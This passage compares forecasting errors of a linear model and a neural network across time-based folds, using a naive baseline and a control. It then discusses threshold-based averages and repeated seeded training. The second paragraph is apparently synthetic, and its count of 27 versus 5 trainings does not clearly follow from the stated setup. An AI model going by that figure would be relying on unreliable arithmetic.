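The linear model has a lower average error across folds than the network, 8.96 against 9.58, but the network has the lower error in both of the last two years. The network's raw error rises from 2021 to 2022 although its training set doubles. The naive error rises even more, which shows that 2022 was a hard year, and the ratio of the network's error to the naive error falls from 1.10 to 0.90. The control stays at about 1.08 throughout, so the network's improvement comes from the longer history and not from easier test years.

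If the retailer had decided in advance to use only folds with at least 200 training weeks, the averages would be 8.05 for the network and 8.80 for the linear model. The retailer can report both pairs of averages, because the table shows where each comes from. Only two folds meet that threshold, so the retailer should also repeat each training with several sets of starting weights and publish the spread. With three runs each, the network and the control together take 27 trainings, compared with 5 when reporting only the fold average.
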